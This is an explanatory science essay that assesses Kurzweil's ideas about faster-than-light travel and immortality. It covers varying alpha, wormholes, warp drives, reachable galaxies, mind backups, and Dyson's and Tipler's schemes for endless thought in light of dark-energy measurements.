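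Hamdan and Davis (2015), in *Bound on the variation in the fine structure constant*, allowed for uncertainties in the nuclear physics and still put any change below about 10 parts per billion. But samarium's capture rate rises to a peak and then falls as the preferred energy shifts, so a single measured rate fits two values of alpha. In Gould and colleagues' other solution, alpha falls by 7.2 to 9.3 parts in 10^8. Data from other elements in the ore count against it, but Uzan (2024), in *Fundamental constants*, writes that nobody can yet eliminate a solution of this kind. Neither solution includes the 4.5 parts in 10^8 that Kurzweil cited.

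### Clocks and alpha today

A fall in alpha of 4.5 parts in 10^8 over two billion years averages about 2 × 10^-17 a year, and atomic clocks can now detect a drift that slow. A ytterbium ion absorbs light at two very precise frequencies. If alpha changed by a small fraction, the ratio of the two frequencies would change by about seven times that fraction. Filzinger, Dörscher and colleagues tracked the ratio in Germany from 2016 to 2022 (*Improved limits on the coupling of ultralight bosonic dark matter to photons*, 2023). Lide, Hardin and Sanner measured it in Colorado to about four parts in 10^17 and combined their value with earlier data (*Optical Ion Clock with Engineered Immunity to Motion-Induced Frequency Shifts*, 2026).

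| Evidence | Period | Yearly change in alpha, in units of 10^-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Oklo, Lamoreaux and Torgerson | Past 2 billion years | −225 |
| Oklo, Gould and colleagues, main solution | Past 2 billion years | −55 to +120 |
| Oklo, Gould and colleagues, other solution | Past 2 billion years | −465 to −360 |
| Clocks, Filzinger and colleagues | 2016 to 2022 | +1.8 ± 2.5 |
| Clocks, Lide and colleagues | Up to 2026 | +2.4 ± 2.7 |

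If alpha were still falling at the 2004 rate, the newest clock comparison would have found a drift more than 80 times the measurement uncertainty. Clocks detect only changes happening now, so they can't rule out a change that ended long ago.

Kurzweil's plan also requires engineers to control the speed of light. He reasoned that if it had changed over time, some condition must have caused the change, and engineers could learn to control that condition. Filzinger and colleagues tested one candidate, gravity. The Sun's gravitational potential at the Earth varies over the year because the Earth's distance from the Sun varies. Their limit implies that alpha stays the same through this cycle to within a few parts in 10^18.

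### Why a different alpha would not help

Experiments can detect changes only in pure numbers such as alpha, as Ellis and Uzan (2005) explain in *'c' is the speed of light, isn't it?*. How one interprets a change in alpha depends on which constants one assumes are fixed. Alpha also equals μ₀e²c/(4πħ), where μ₀ is the magnetic constant, so if μ₀ is fixed instead of ε₀, the same fall in alpha would mean that light had slowed down. If c is fixed, the fall could mean that the electron's charge had shrunk.

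Ellis and Uzan also distinguish the speed of light waves from the limiting speed built into space and time, although the two are normally equal. If only light waves slowed down, something else might overtake them, as fast electrons overtake light in water, but it still couldn't exceed the limiting speed. If the limiting speed itself rose, light would speed up with it, so a message would arrive sooner but still couldn't travel faster than light.

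A higher limit would still be useful, but an extra 13 metres per second would shorten the 2.5-million-year journey to Andromeda by only about six weeks. Getting there in 300 years would require an effect about 180 billion times as large. Kurzweil compares the task to aviation, which developed from a slight difference in air pressure above and below a wing. Aircraft designers could measure that difference and learn how it grows with the wing's size and speed, but nobody has a reliable measurement of a changing alpha. Engineers would also have to alter conditions all the way to Andromeda, and whatever they sent to do it could travel no faster than the existing limit.

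Some cosmologists have proposed that light travelled much faster in the early universe. George Ellis objects in *Note on Varying Speed of Light Cosmologies* that c appears throughout physics, so anyone who lets it vary must rework all the theories that depend on it, not just a couple of formulas. Magueijo and Moffat (2007), in *Comments on "Note on varying speed of light theories"*, reply that these theories differ and should be judged case by case. In one family of them, matter and gravity follow different geometries, so light and gravitational waves could travel at different speeds. In 2017, light and gravitational waves from a collision of neutron stars about 130 million light years away reached Earth within two seconds of each other, so any difference between their speeds today must be tiny.

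### Wormholes

The route through a wormhole could be far shorter than the route outside, so a traveller could arrive before light that took the outside route, without overtaking any light in the tunnel. In 1988 Michael Morris and Kip Thorne set out what a wormhole would need for a traveller to use it. In *General formalism, classification, and demystification of the current warp-drive spacetimes*, Barzegar, Buchert and Vigneron (2026) credit them with reviving the subject and identifying its main difficulty, the need for exotic matter to hold the wormhole open.

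The need for exotic matter follows from the shape of the tunnel. Light rays converge as they approach the throat and spread out again beyond it. The gravity of ordinary matter pulls rays together, so the throat must contain something that pushes them apart. If ρ is its energy density and p its pressure along the tunnel, it must satisfy

ρ + p < 0.

Tension counts as negative pressure. In a steel cable, the tension is tiny compared with the energy density of the cable's mass, so the sum of energy density (ρ) and pressure (p) is far above zero. In the wormhole's throat, the tension would have to exceed the energy density, and a traveller who moved through fast enough would measure negative energy density. The null energy condition is the assumption that ρ + p is never negative in any direction. The weak energy condition also requires that no observer measures a negative energy density.

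Quantum theory allows some negative energy. It predicts about −0.0004 joules per cubic metre between two metal plates one micron (a thousandth of a millimetre) apart, and experimenters have measured the resulting pull between such plates, the Casimir effect. Kurzweil suggested that a wormhole a few microns wide would be enough, since a civilisation would only need to send nanobots and information. In a simple design with a throat one micron in radius, the energy density plus pressure (ρ + p) would be about −5 × 10^54 joules per cubic metre, some 10^58 times the energy density between the plates. Kurzweil also wrote that adding energy could enlarge the tiny wormholes that may exist at subatomic scales, but ordinary energy has the wrong sign to hold a throat open.

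His other hope was to find natural wormholes left over from the Big Bang, which the physicists David Hochberg and Thomas Kephart had proposed. Astronomers haven't found any.

If wormholes could exist, they might even make Kurzweil's schedule possible. Suppose engineers kept one mouth on Earth and sent the other to Andromeda so fast that its clock ran about 8,300 times slower than clocks on Earth. The trip would take 2.5 million years by clocks on Earth, but the travelling mouth would age only 300 years. Seen through the short tunnel, the clocks at the two mouths would stay in step, so someone who entered the mouth on Earth after 300 years would come out in Andromeda. Per unit of mass, the travelling mouth would need only slightly more energy than the Large Hadron Collider gives its protons.

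The same effect could produce a time machine, as Morris, Thorne and Ulvi Yurtsever showed in 1988. Suppose one mouth makes a round trip at 80 percent of the speed of light. The trip takes ten years on Earth, but the mouth ages only six. Someone who enters it on its return comes out of the other mouth in year six, four years earlier, which creates the same paradox as a reply that arrives before its question. Stephen Hawking conjectured that the laws of physics always prevent this, but nobody has proved it.

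Some newer wormhole designs avoid the paradox because they aren't shortcuts. In 2018 Juan Maldacena, Alexey Milekhin and Fedor Popov described a wormhole joining two magnetically charged black holes, in which quantum fields provide the negative energy. A signal would take longer to pass through it than to travel between its mouths through the space outside. In 2020 Maldacena and Milekhin described one large enough for people, based on a speculative theory with an extra dimension. A traveller would cross it in less than a second by their own clock, while thousands of years passed outside.

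### Warp drives

In 1994 the physicist Miguel Alcubierre described a bubble of space that could carry a ship at any speed. Space contracts in front of the bubble and expands behind it. The ship floats inside without feeling any acceleration, and its clock keeps time with clocks at home. It never overtakes the light beside it. In units where the speed of light is 1, the geometry is

ds² = −dt² + (dx − v f dt)² + dy² + dz²,

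where v is the bubble's speed and f is a function that is about 1 inside the bubble and falls to 0 outside. Space is nearly flat in both regions, so the curvature is concentrated in the wall.

Alcubierre chose the geometry first and used Einstein's equations to find out what matter it would need. Garattini and Zatrimaylov (2024), in *Black Holes, Warp Drives, and Energy Conditions*, give the energy density, which in ordinary units is

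ρ = −(c²v² / 32πG) × (f′)² × sin²θ.

Here G is the gravitational constant, f′ is how steeply f changes across the wall, and θ is the angle from the direction of travel. Everything after the minus sign is positive or zero, so the energy density is never positive. This holds at every speed, so even a slow bubble needs negative energy. For a bubble with a radius of 100 metres and a wall one metre thick, travelling at the speed of light, the total energy is equivalent to about minus half the mass of the Sun. At 1 percent of the speed of light, it is about minus 19 Earth masses.

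A bubble wall one metre thick would also break a quantum limit. Larry Ford and Thomas Roman found that the stronger a burst of negative energy is, the sooner it must end. In the simplest case, a burst that lasts ten times as long must be ten thousand times weaker. Michael Pfenning and Ford applied this limit to Alcubierre's bubble and found that its wall could hardly be thicker than the Planck length, about 10^-35 metres. A thinner wall needs more energy, and this one would need the equivalent of ten billion times the mass of the visible universe, as dos Santos Pereira (2025) recounts in *The Warp Drive*. Chris Van den Broeck later reduced the requirement to a few times the mass of the Sun with a bubble that is microscopic on the outside but large on the inside.

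A black hole could also reduce the negative energy needed. Garattini and Zatrimaylov calculate that when a small bubble heads straight for a black hole, v, its speed in the formula, is replaced by v − √(R/r), where R is the black hole's radius, r is the distance from its centre, and speeds are measured in units of the speed of light. Outside the black hole, √(R/r) is always less than 1, so a bubble moving faster than light would still need some negative energy.

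The crew could not create or steer a bubble that travels faster than light, because no signal from the ship could reach the front of it. Somebody travelling slower than light would have to prepare the route in advance. Barzegar and colleagues also cite a calculation in which radiation builds up exponentially at the edge of a faster-than-light bubble and would probably destroy it.

### The search for positive energy

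Jessica Santiago, Sebastian Schuster and Matt Visser proved a theorem about a large family of warp drives, including Alcubierre's, in which space is flat at each moment and the warping lies in how space flows from place to place. For observers who move with the flow, the energy density has two parts. One adds up to zero over all of space, as long as the flow dies away fast enough far from the bubble. The other is zero where the flow doesn't swirl, and becomes more negative the more it swirls. The total energy therefore can't be positive, so positive energy in one place requires negative energy in another.

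The theorem covers only this family and assumes that the warp field is suitably confined, and the conclusion about the null energy condition needs further assumptions (Le, 2026, *Observer-robust energy condition verification for warp drive spacetimes*).

In 2020, Erik Lentz proposed an apparent counterexample to the theorem, a faster-than-light bubble with no swirl. He claimed that ordinary plasma could produce it because the bubble's energy density was nowhere negative. Celmaster and Rubin (2025) recalculated the energy density in *Violations of the Weak Energy Condition for Lentz Warp Drives* and found negative regions. They traced the mistake partly to a wrong sign. Lentz's formula also did not solve the equation on which his argument for positive energy depended.

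Celmaster and Rubin then repaired the design as far as they could and tried another with a different shape. Both still needed negative energy. They had to reconstruct part of Lentz's design from a picture because he hadn't given a formula for it, but the theorem independently predicts the same outcome.

Dos Santos Pereira still argues in the thesis that negative energy may not be strictly necessary. The solutions include a fluid with positive density, but only if f takes complex values. This is because the formula for Alcubierre's energy density contains minus a square, which is positive only when the squared number is imaginary, and a real geometry needs real distances.

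Some warp drive designs that stay below the speed of light appear to need only positive energy. Alexey Bobrick and Gianni Martire described a class of them in 2021. In 2024, Jared Fuchs and colleagues proposed a shell of matter about 20 metres in radius with more than twice the mass of Jupiter. The shell moves at constant speed and would need ordinary propulsion to start moving, so it offers no advantage over a rocket. Barzegar and colleagues question whether the matter assumed for the shell is consistent with its geometry.

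The paper argues that warp drives have a more basic problem than negative energy. Designers usually choose a spacetime geometry and calculate the matter it requires, without showing that any real matter would behave that way. Some designs also conflict with global hyperbolicity, the requirement that conditions at one time determine what happens later. The paper lists 37 errors in published work on warp drives and proves several new theorems against such drives.

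Le tested four well-known designs with software that tracks rounding errors to give rigorous limits. All four violated the null energy condition in the bubble wall at the settings tested. Checking only one group of observers can mislead. In the design that looked most favourable, observers moving with the flow would miss about 73 percent of the sampled places where the weak energy condition fails.

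A few proposals fall outside these results. Le mentions Huey's faster-than-light drive, which uses thin membranes and satisfies the weak energy condition. But the membranes are not confined to a finite region, so nobody could build them around a ship.

### What nobody has proved

The objections to wormholes and warp drives rest largely on the energy conditions. These do not follow from general relativity, because Einstein's equations allow any kind of matter. Physicists adopted the conditions because familiar matter obeys them, but quantum fields are known to violate the null and weak versions.

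A weaker assumption, which has held up better, is that negative energy never outweighs positive energy along the path of a light ray, provided that no faster route connects points on the path. If this is true, no wormhole can be a shortcut, which is consistent with the long tunnels that Maldacena and his colleagues found. In 2016 and 2017, theorists proved a version of the assumption for a broad class of quantum fields in flat spacetime. Nobody has proved it for fields that also bend spacetime, as those in a wormhole would.

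Ken Olum proved in 1998 that faster-than-light travel requires negative energy, given a particular definition of such travel and an assumption about how light rays meet matter. According to Le, Barak Shoshany and Ben Snodgrass argue that the assumption fails for many warp drive designs, including Alcubierre's. Direct calculation shows that Alcubierre's design needs negative energy anyway, but their argument leaves open the possibility that a design nobody has thought of would not.

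Ford and Roman's limits have gaps too. They derived the limits in flat spacetime, for fields that don't interact with one another. A bubble wall near the Planck length would also be so thin that physicists expect general relativity to fail there, and they have no finished theory of quantum gravity to replace it.

These gaps are not evidence that a short cut exists. Celmaster and Rubin note that nobody has described a warp drive made from quantum fields, and no laboratory has produced negative energy on anything like the required scale. Greater intelligence could help with the mathematics, since AI has already proved hard theorems about existing physical theories. But it might equally prove that quantum fields can never hold a short cut open. Kurzweil would then need new physics for wormholes as well as for a faster speed of light.

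## How far a mind could spread and how long it could last

If medicine or mind backups ended death from ageing, a civilisation could spread to billions of galaxies and outlast the stars, even if nobody ever travelled faster than light. It would never reach most of the galaxies astronomers can see, though, and living forever would take more than a cure for ageing.

### The galaxies still within reach

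Gravity holds each group of galaxies together, but the space between groups is expanding. Astronomers found in 1998 that this expansion is speeding up, and they call the unknown cause dark energy. If its density never changes, the distances between groups will eventually double every 12 billion years.

A beam of light leaving Earth now would have to cross gaps that keep growing. Its progress is easiest to follow on a map that stretches along with space, so that the galaxies stay in the same places on it. With steady doubling, the beam would cross about 8.7 billion light years of the map in the first 12 billion years, 4.3 billion in the next 12 billion, then 2.2 billion, and so on. The total approaches 17.3 billion light years but never exceeds it. In general,

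furthest reach = ∫ c dt / a(t),

where the integral runs from now into the endless future, c is the speed of light and a(t) is the scale of space at time t compared with today.

Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, uses the measured expansion to calculate that the reachable region has a radius of 16.5 billion light years. It holds about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 percent of those in the observable universe. Each year the radius shrinks by about one light year, with the expansion of space factored out, and about three galaxies become permanently unreachable. This annual loss is only one part in five billion, so there is little reason to hurry. Waiting a million years would put about 0.02 percent of the galaxies out of reach, and waiting a billion years about 20 percent. After roughly 150 billion years, only the Milky Way's group of 55 galaxies would still be reachable.

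A probe that maintained half the speed of light would get half as far as light, and so would reach only an eighth as many galaxies.

### Six hours of sunlight

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how a civilisation could send a machine to every galaxy within its range. Robots first dismantle Mercury and turn the material into mirrors and solar collectors around the Sun. Each batch of collectors powers the mining for the next, so the job takes only about 31 years. Electromagnetic launchers then fire probes directly at their target galaxies. Each probe carries a rocket for slowing down and a replicator, a machine that can build copies of itself from an asteroid. On arrival, the copies build collectors around a new star and launch probes at the other stars in that galaxy.

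| Rocket for slowing down | Launch speed, compared with light | Mass of each probe | Furthest distance, in light years | Galaxies reached | Solar output needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 4.0 billion | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 7.6 billion | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kilograms | 13.3 billion | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

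The last column assumes that the collectors turn a third of the sunlight into power and that the launchers waste half of it. The fusion launch would still take as much energy as humanity would use in billions of years at its present rate. The galaxy counts are lower than Ord's partly because they include only bright galaxies. They are also lower because the probes coast after launch, and the expansion of space gradually slows them relative to the galaxies they pass.

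The figures depend on a 30-gram replicator, a mass Armstrong and Sandberg justify by comparing it with an acorn's. With a 500-tonne replicator, based on a 1980 design, the fusion launch would take 11,400 years of sunlight, which is still short compared with the journey.

Dust is a bigger problem, because at 99 percent of the speed of light a speck weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that each probe exposes only one square centimetre to the dust, and conclude that two fusion probes per galaxy would be enough. But a 15-tonne probe that thin would be 19 kilometres long even if it were solid iron. In their formula, the number of probes needed grows exponentially with the area exposed, so if each probe exposed 100 square centimetres, reaching one of the furthest galaxies would take trillions of them. The plan therefore needs good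 shielding, which they leave out for simplicity. They make a strong case that a civilisation able to use a star's full output would have enough energy, but building machines that still work after billions of years in space looks much harder.

Even at light speed, intelligence would spread far more slowly than in Kurzweil's scenario, in which it could fill the universe within 300 years if the speed of light were no barrier. Light that leaves Earth now will pass only a few hundred thousand stars in 300 years, and the Milky Way has more than a hundred billion. A civilisation spreading at light speed would need about 30 billion years to reach half of the galaxies within range and 100 billion to reach 99 percent. In the talk where he gave the 300-year figure, Kurzweil accepted that the spread would be slow without shortcuts.

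The settlers would also lose contact with one another. A probe can return only if it turns back within about 8.2 billion light years. Once the 150 billion years are over, no group of galaxies will be able to send anything to another, so one civilisation will have become millions or billions of separate ones.

### The condition for surviving forever

For someone whose hazard rate at time t is h(t),

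chance of surviving forever = exp(−∫ h(t) dt),

with the integral again running from now into the endless future. The chance is above zero only if the total hazard is finite. A low hazard isn't enough, and neither is one that falls towards zero too slowly.

The table shows three people who each start with a 1 in 1,000 risk of dying per year. The first person's risk stays the same. The second person's risk after t years is 0.001/(1 + t/1,000), so it halves in the first thousand years and then falls more and more slowly. The third person's risk halves every century.

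| Hazard | Alive after 1,000 years | After 10,000 years | After 1 million years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 37% | 0.005% | Practically zero | 0 |
| Falling slowly | 50% | 9% | 0.1% | 0 |
| Halving every century | 87% | 87% | 87% | 87% |

The third person's risk of dying falls so fast that almost all the danger they will ever face comes in the first few centuries. No known treatment or machine lowers risk this way, because it would have to keep removing causes of death forever.

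### What backup copies add

Copies of a mind could lower the hazard, if a restored copy counts as survival. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, studied how many would be needed. Suppose each copy has a 1 percent chance of destruction per year, independently of the others. If nobody replaces lost copies, the chance that at least one of N copies is left after t years is

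1 − (1 − e^(−0.01t))^N.

Each tenfold increase in the number of copies adds only about 230 years here. A set of ten lasts 293 years on average, and a set of a thousand lasts 749.

Replacing lost copies makes the mind likely to last far longer. If the owner replaces them at the end of each year, the mind dies only when all N copies fail in the same year, which has a probability of 0.01^N. But some causes could destroy every copy at once, such as a war or a fault in the program that makes the copies. The last column of the table adds a one-in-a-million risk per year of such an event.

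| Copies | Average survival without replacement | With yearly replacement | With replacement and a shared risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 years | 100 years | 100 years |
| 2 | 150 years | 10,000 years | 9,900 years |
| 3 | 183 years | 1 million years | 500,000 years |
| 10 | 293 years | 10^20 years | 1 million years |
| 1,000 | 749 years | 10^2000 years | 1 million years |

With a fixed number of copies, the chance of surviving forever is still zero, because all of them will eventually fail in the same year. Sandberg and Armstrong prove that the number has to grow, but only as fast as the logarithm of time. For example, someone could keep three copies for the first ten years, four until year 100, five until year 1,000, and so on. By year 10^20 there would be 22 copies. If the copies shared no risks, the chance of ever losing the mind would be about 1 in 90,000.

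Two copies can be enough for a mind to last forever if each copy's own risk is also falling. If each has the slowly falling hazard from the earlier table, and a lost copy is again replaced within the year, the yearly chance of losing both is the square of the chance of losing one. The chance of losing both then falls fast enough that its sum over all years is finite. This gives the mind a 99.9 percent chance of lasting forever, while a single copy with the same hazard has no chance.

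Sandberg and Armstrong expect shared causes to be the main danger in practice. The last column shows that beyond a handful of copies, adding more doesn't help, but lowering the shared risk does. Spreading copies across galaxies would protect them from a local war or an exploding star. But once the galaxy groups have lost contact, no group could replace a copy lost in another. Each group would then have to survive on its own resources, like the copies in the second column. All the groups would still depend on matter that can store information and on a supply of usable energy.

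### What it costs to erase a bit

Computers and brains use energy and give off heat. Most of that heat comes from imperfect engineering, but erasing information has a minimum cost that no design can avoid. A bit of memory can be in either of two states. Erasing it puts it into one fixed state whatever it was before, and the second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow the number of possible states to shrink unless the surroundings gain at least as much disorder. The eraser must therefore release heat of at least

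E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. This is Landauer's principle. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. It is about a hundred times lower at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the present temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang.

The principle applies only to erasing information. A computer that never erased any could in theory run on arbitrarily little energy if it worked slowly enough, but it would fill its memory unless it undid its earlier steps.

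### Dyson's plan for endless thought

As the universe expands and cools, erasing a bit of information can take less energy. In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson used this to argue that a civilisation could think forever on a finite amount of energy. Like the functionalists, he assumed that consciousness doesn't need flesh and blood. If it does need them, life must stay warm and will eventually run out of fuel.

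Dyson also assumed that a mind rebuilt to run at half the temperature would think half as fast but have the same experiences. Each thought would then use half the energy, and thoughts would come half as often, so the mind would need a quarter of the power.

Cooling alone doesn't work, because a colder body finds it harder to get rid of heat. The power a mind needs falls as T², but the most it can radiate falls as T³, so below some temperature it would overheat. Dyson's answer was hibernation. The civilisation would be awake for a fraction g of the time and keep radiating heat while it slept. Over all time,

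total thought ∝ ∫ g T dt and total energy ∝ ∫ g T² dt.

If g falls in proportion to T, and T falls as t^(−p), the first integral (total thought) becomes ∫ t^(−2p) dt, which is infinite if p is at most 1/2. The second (total energy) becomes ∫ t^(−3p) dt, which is finite if p is more than 1/3. Any p above 1/3 and up to 1/2 therefore gives infinite thought for finite energy.

Dyson chose an exponent of 3/8. With this choice, the civilisation would be awake about 3 percent of the time when the universe was 10,000 times its present age. Its total experience would grow without limit, but only tenfold each time the universe's age increased 10,000-fold. Dyson estimated that a society as complex as present-day humanity could run forever on the energy the Sun gives off in a few hours.

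### Krauss and Starkman's objections

Dyson wrote before anyone knew that the universe's expansion was speeding up. Krauss and Starkman show in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that his plan fails if dark energy is constant. An accelerating universe has a horizon, a distance beyond which nothing can reach the observer, and according to quantum theory this horizon fills space with faint radiation that never cools. Ord puts the radiation's temperature at about 10^-30 degrees above absolute zero, which the universe will approach in around 1.4 trillion years.

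After that, the energy needed for each thought stops falling. The reachable energy is finite, so the total number of thoughts can't exceed that energy divided by the minimum needed for one thought. The radiation can't serve as fuel, because cooling something enough for the radiation to warm it takes more energy than the warming gives back.

Krauss and Starkman also argue that the plan would fail in any universe that expands forever, because hibernation needs an alarm clock and every clock eventually breaks. Sandberg and Armstrong's growing stock of copies could in principle keep a working clock available, but the stock would need ever more matter, and Krauss and Starkman calculate that a civilisation can gather only a finite amount even if the universe is infinite.

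Krauss and Starkman's objection about memory is harder to answer. A memory of n bits has 2^n possible states, so a mind with finite memory must either erase old information, which takes energy, or eventually return to an earlier state. They don't think endlessly reshuffling the same data should count as life.

According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson replied that replacing digital computers with analog ones could save the argument. An analog memory stores a number in a continuous quantity. In his original paper, Dyson suggested using the angle between two stars, which a civilisation could measure to more decimal places as the stars moved apart. This might work in a universe that expands without accelerating. If the expansion accelerates, stars in other groups disappear from view, and *The Beginning and the End* cites Dyson himself as concluding that the plan then fails.

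The finite total could still be vast. Dyson estimated that a person processes the equivalent of about 10^23 bits per second, counting everything the body does. If a civilisation could convert the Sun's entire mass into energy and erase bits at the lowest temperature, it could sustain roughly 10^69 years of one person's experience. That is an upper bound, since nobody knows how to build a computer that works near 10^-30 degrees. Ord notes that other researchers have questioned whether waiting for lower temperatures would help as much as such figures suggest.

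### Tipler's collapsing universe

Tipler's scheme for sending endless signals across a collapsing universe is also meant to allow endless thought. The universe would end after a finite time, but he argues that minds could speed up without limit before then. If the first thought took a year and each later thought took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into two years. He calls the universe's final moment the Omega Point.

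The collapse would bring everything closer together, so signals would cross the universe in less and less time. It would also raise the temperature, so erasing each bit would take more energy. Dyson calculated in 1979 that a mind close to the temperature of the background radiation would need infinite energy for a finite amount of experience before the end. Tipler responds that machines could steer the universe into collapsing faster in some directions than in others. This would create temperature differences, and he argues that the energy available from them would grow without limit.

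Even if the universe did collapse, the plan would depend on unknown physics. All but a finite number of the thoughts would have to take place after matter had become so dense that physicists expect general relativity to fail. Nobody has a tested theory of what happens at such densities, or any reason to think a machine could survive them.

### Will the universe collapse?

If dark energy is constant, the universe will never collapse. In March 2025 the team behind DESI, an instrument on a telescope in Arizona, reported signs that dark energy may be weakening. They had mapped nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars and measured how fast space had expanded at different times, using a pattern left by sound waves in the early universe as a ruler.

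DESI's data alone are compatible with constant dark energy. According to Centrum.cz's *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě*, the preference for changing dark energy reaches 3.1 standard deviations when the data are combined with the radiation from the Big Bang. Chance alone would produce a result that strong about once in 500 tries. When supernovae are added, the preference ranges from 2.8 to 4.2, depending on the catalogue. Physicists usually require five standard deviations before claiming a discovery.

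Supernovae are also the most disputed part of the evidence. El Cronista's *¿El universo al borde del colapso?* reports that Young-Wook Lee's team in Seoul adjusted the brightness of supernovae for the age of their host galaxies and concluded that the acceleration of the universe's expansion may be weakening. But *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (Lea, 2026) reported in June that the acceleration continues. Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) adds that another result this year moved part of the evidence back towards constant dark energy.

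It is still unclear whether dark energy is fading. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, quotes the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans as very convinced that the universe may be expanding differently than expected, but describes a collapse of the universe as only a remote possibility. The DESI team's full five-year analysis, covering 47 million galaxies and quasars, is due in 2027.

Weakening dark energy would not by itself make the universe collapse. Science Times' *Weakening Dark Energy and DESI Galaxy Maps* (2026) explains that if dark energy faded to nothing, the universe would probably keep expanding forever. A collapse would require dark energy to become negative, so that it pulled galaxies together.

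| Future of dark energy | Expansion | Limit on reach | Prospects for endless thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | Accelerates forever | 16.5 billion light years | Dyson's plan fails at the lowest temperature |
| Fades to nothing | Slows but never stops | No fixed distance | Dyson's plan might work if someone can answer the objections about clocks and memory |
| Becomes negative | Stops and reverses | Set by the time left | Tipler's plan has the collapse it needs, but relies on unknown physics |

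If the DESI signal is confirmed, it will therefore help Dyson's plan more than Tipler's. Ord thinks Dyson's plan might just be possible without accelerating expansion. However, we can't be sure from measurements of dark energy so far how it will behave for the rest of time.

### A million years and forever

Nearly all of this matters little to someone who wants to live for a million years, because the Sun will shine for billions of years and the smallest stars for trillions. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a person would need an average risk of death of about 1 in 1.4 million per year. The obstacles would be accidents, wars and faults that destroy every backup at once. Better engineering and safer institutions could reduce all of these risks, and greater intelligence might help with both.

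Immortality requires the total hazard to stay finite over endless time. If dark energy is constant, this is impossible, because a mind will eventually run out of energy and die, however many copies it has. No improvement in medicine or computing would change this. Krauss and Starkman mention creating new universes and sending information into them as one possible escape, but call it vastly more speculative than anything else they discuss.
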